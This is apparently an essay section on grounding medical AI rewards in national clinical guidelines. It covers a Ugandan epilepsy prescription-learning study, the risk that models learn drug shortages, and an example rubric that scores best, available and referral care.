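The guideline-based systems built so far mostly use American or British sources. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes AMIE, a Google research system with a library of 627 documents, 527 from NICE and 100 from *BMJ Best Practice*. Tan and colleagues list earlier tests, including one that relies on American cancer and heart societies and another that relies on NICE.

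*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to building the first two steps of Qhala's proposal. Its software reads a guideline, writes questions, does a GRADE-style review of the evidence, and produces criteria with citations. Clinicians agreed with the software's judgments 90% of the time. The team works at a Beijing hospital and the Chinese company Ant Group, but its first published set, 92 questions on lung cancer, is based on an American guideline.

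Some rubrics don't specify a country. A general criterion in *Health-SCORE* requires answers to follow the "latest clinical guidelines" for the condition. The grader then has to choose which guidelines to apply, and models know some countries' guidelines much better than others.

Basing rewards on each country's own guidelines would help, but some of those guidelines are old. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared editions of *BMJ Best Practice* from December 2025 and September 2026 and found enough clinical changes to write new cases on 140 topics. A health ministry with a small staff can't revise its guidelines at that pace. Recording each guideline's edition makes old rules easy to find, but a local expert still has to decide what replaces them. Switching automatically to WHO's newest recommendation could send a patient to look for a malaria drug that the country doesn't buy yet.

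Italy and Romania had no national guidelines for many of the bowel cancer cases, so local surgeons judged the answers. This was sensible, but it relied on the expert opinion that Mutisya and colleagues want to reduce.

A health ministry may also copy a richer country's guideline. If the copy calls for a brain scan in a district without a scanner, a rubric linked to it repeats the richer country's assumption that scanners are available, now with an official local source. Each criterion should therefore record the level of facility it applies to, as well as the guideline's country and edition.

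A ministry may have little say over how its national guidelines are used, even if they are good. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African AI evaluation projects and found that Africans often supplied data, languages and tasks while outside institutions controlled the framework and the computing. They count Qhala's paper as a rare case of African researchers setting the framework themselves. But if Kenya published excellent criteria, OpenAI would still decide whether to train on them.

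### Learning from Ugandan prescriptions

Rajesh and colleagues tried learning from local practice instead, using records of children treated for epilepsy in Uganda. The records came from referral centers with specialist pediatric neurologists and were split into two groups, A with 332 patients and B with 367. The model, gpt-oss-120b, was given the notes up to each visit and proposed three combinations from a list of ten drugs. A proposal counted as correct if it exactly matched the drugs the doctor chose, regardless of dose.

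The MANANA system improves the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. After each prediction, a second copy of the model compares the proposals with the real prescription and drafts a lesson. A third copy revises the prompt only when lessons from different visits support the same change, so that one unusual child's case doesn't lead to a general rule. The system learned from 50 patients in group A and used another 20 to compare versions of the prompt.

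At the first visit, the model has no earlier visit to copy from. With a basic prompt, one of its three proposals for that visit matched the doctor's choice for 37% of group A. A prompt written with clinicians' help raised this to 66%, and the learned prompts raised it to 77%. In group B, which was not used in the learning, the figures were 45%, 66% and 73%. MANANA therefore learned something that carried over to other Ugandan records, although a well-written prompt was enough to get most of the improvement.

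The system also estimates how sure it is, so that a specialist can review the doubtful cases. It keeps five versions of the prompt and gives more weight to those that did better on the 20 patients. For each drug combination,

confidence = sum over prompt versions of (version's weight × weight of the combination's rank)

The rank weights are 0.85 for a first choice, 0.11 for a second and 0.04 for a third. If the five versions have equal weight, and four rank the drug valproate first while one ranks it second, the confidence in valproate is 0.2 × (4 × 0.85 + 0.11), or 70%. A clinic that refers every case below 85% confidence would send this one to a specialist.

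| Visits | Top choice matched, group A | Top choice matched, group B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

These figures imply that the top choice matched only 50–55% of the time in the less confident half, so the referrals matter a lot. Rajesh and colleagues also chose the cutoffs after the fact, but a clinic would have to set one in advance.

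Many of the matches were easy because, at later visits, the doctor left the drugs unchanged 85% of the time in group A and 77% in group B. When the doctor changed them, the model included the new combination only 39% of the time in group A and 56% in group B, even with three proposals. The confident predictions may be mostly repeat prescriptions, which clinics need the least help with.

An answer that doesn't match the local prescription can still be acceptable. Two neurologists reviewed the answers the model gave for 60 visits when it was given the prompt that clinicians had helped write. Most of the patients were in the sample because the model had failed to match their prescriptions, but the neurologists accepted its answers in 104 of 120 judgments. One of them agreed with the model's reasoning but pointed out that local doctors prescribe valproate more than levetiracetam, another epilepsy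 drug, because valproate is more widely available and is on the national list.

### Should advice adapt to shortages?

The valproate comment shows why matching local practice is risky. Rajesh and colleagues warn that a model trained to match prescriptions may also learn the shortages behind them. Suppose levetiracetam would be best for 40 of every 100 children, but the pharmacy has it only one month in ten, so only about 4 in 100 are recorded as taking it. A model that matches those records will keep recommending it for about 4 in 100 even after the supply becomes steady, and if doctors follow the model, the new records will show the same low rate.

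Girls who may later become pregnant would be at greater risk than other patients. Doctors try to avoid giving them valproate because it can cause serious birth defects. If the model learns only that valproate is the usual drug, a 15-year-old girl could keep taking it after a safer one becomes available.

Outcome records might not correct this, because they contain no evidence about a drug that nobody received. Local records also include ordinary mistakes, which a model can learn along with the practices that shortages caused.

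But ignoring shortages can harm the same child. A family may spend its savings looking for levetiracetam, or start it and run out, and stopping an epilepsy drug suddenly can cause seizures. A drug the clinic always has may be the better treatment, even if another would be better with a reliable supply.

Based on these cases, I think it is better to adapt the plan to the shortage without lowering the medical standard.

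A shortage should be recorded in information that staff can change, such as the clinic's stock list, and not trained into the model. MANANA has an advantage because its lessons are readable text, so if levetiracetam arrives, a doctor can find and delete the lesson that favors valproate. It is hard to remove a preference that a reward has trained into a model.

### Best care, available care and referral

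A model can adapt the plan without hiding the standard by giving the best treatment, the best option within reach, and when the patient should go elsewhere. For the dog bite in an Indian village, it would name the full treatment, advise starting the vaccine today, and send the patient to a hospital for the immunoglobulin.

A rubric could score each part separately and change with the stock. The points here are invented.

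| Criterion | Clinic has no immunoglobulin | Clinic has immunoglobulin |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that full treatment is vaccine plus immunoglobulin | +4 | +4 |
| Recommends starting the vaccine at the clinic today | +8 | +8 |
| Recommends immunoglobulin at the clinic today | 0 | +8 |
| Sends the patient to a hospital for immunoglobulin | +8 | −4 |
| Presents the vaccine alone as full treatment | −6 | −6 |

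The positive points in each column add up to 20. An answer that repeats the national guideline and recommends both treatments at the clinic scores 12/20, or 0.60, when immunoglobulin is out of stock and 1.00 when it is in stock. An answer that treats the shortage as normal and calls the vaccine alone sufficient scores 0.10 in both cases. The three-part answer scores 1.00 during the shortage, but 0.40 if the model still sends patients to the hospital after the clinic restocks.

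To do well in both columns, a model has to adjust its advice to the stock list. Researchers could test this by asking the same question twice and changing only the line about immunoglobulin. In training, the conversation has to include that line, or the reward will again average over settings that the model can't tell apart. One neurologist in the Ugandan study similarly suggested that the clinician enter the available and affordable drugs before the visit.

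Severe malaria is a harder case because children in CARAMAL who received a suppository were less likely to reach a hospital. The rubric should therefore give at least as many points for the referral as for the dose, and penalize any answer that implies the suppository is a cure.

The only epilepsy drug in stock may be unsuitable for the patient. If the pharmacy has only valproate and the patient is a 15-year-old girl, an answer shouldn't earn points just for choosing an available drug. It should explain valproate's risks and recommend contacting a specialist about alternatives, without telling her to stop her current drug suddenly.

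The format also makes answers longer. A mother whose child won't wake needs to hear about the suppository and the journey first, and may not need to hear about intensive care in Kampala. Naming the best treatment could earn fewer points in an emergency and more when a clinician is planning months of care. If the clinic already has the best treatment, one sentence can cover both the best option and the available one.

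If the model names the missing treatment, a clinic's software could also count how often it recommended levetiracetam or immunoglobulin when the clinic had none. The clinic could then send that count to the people who order its drugs.
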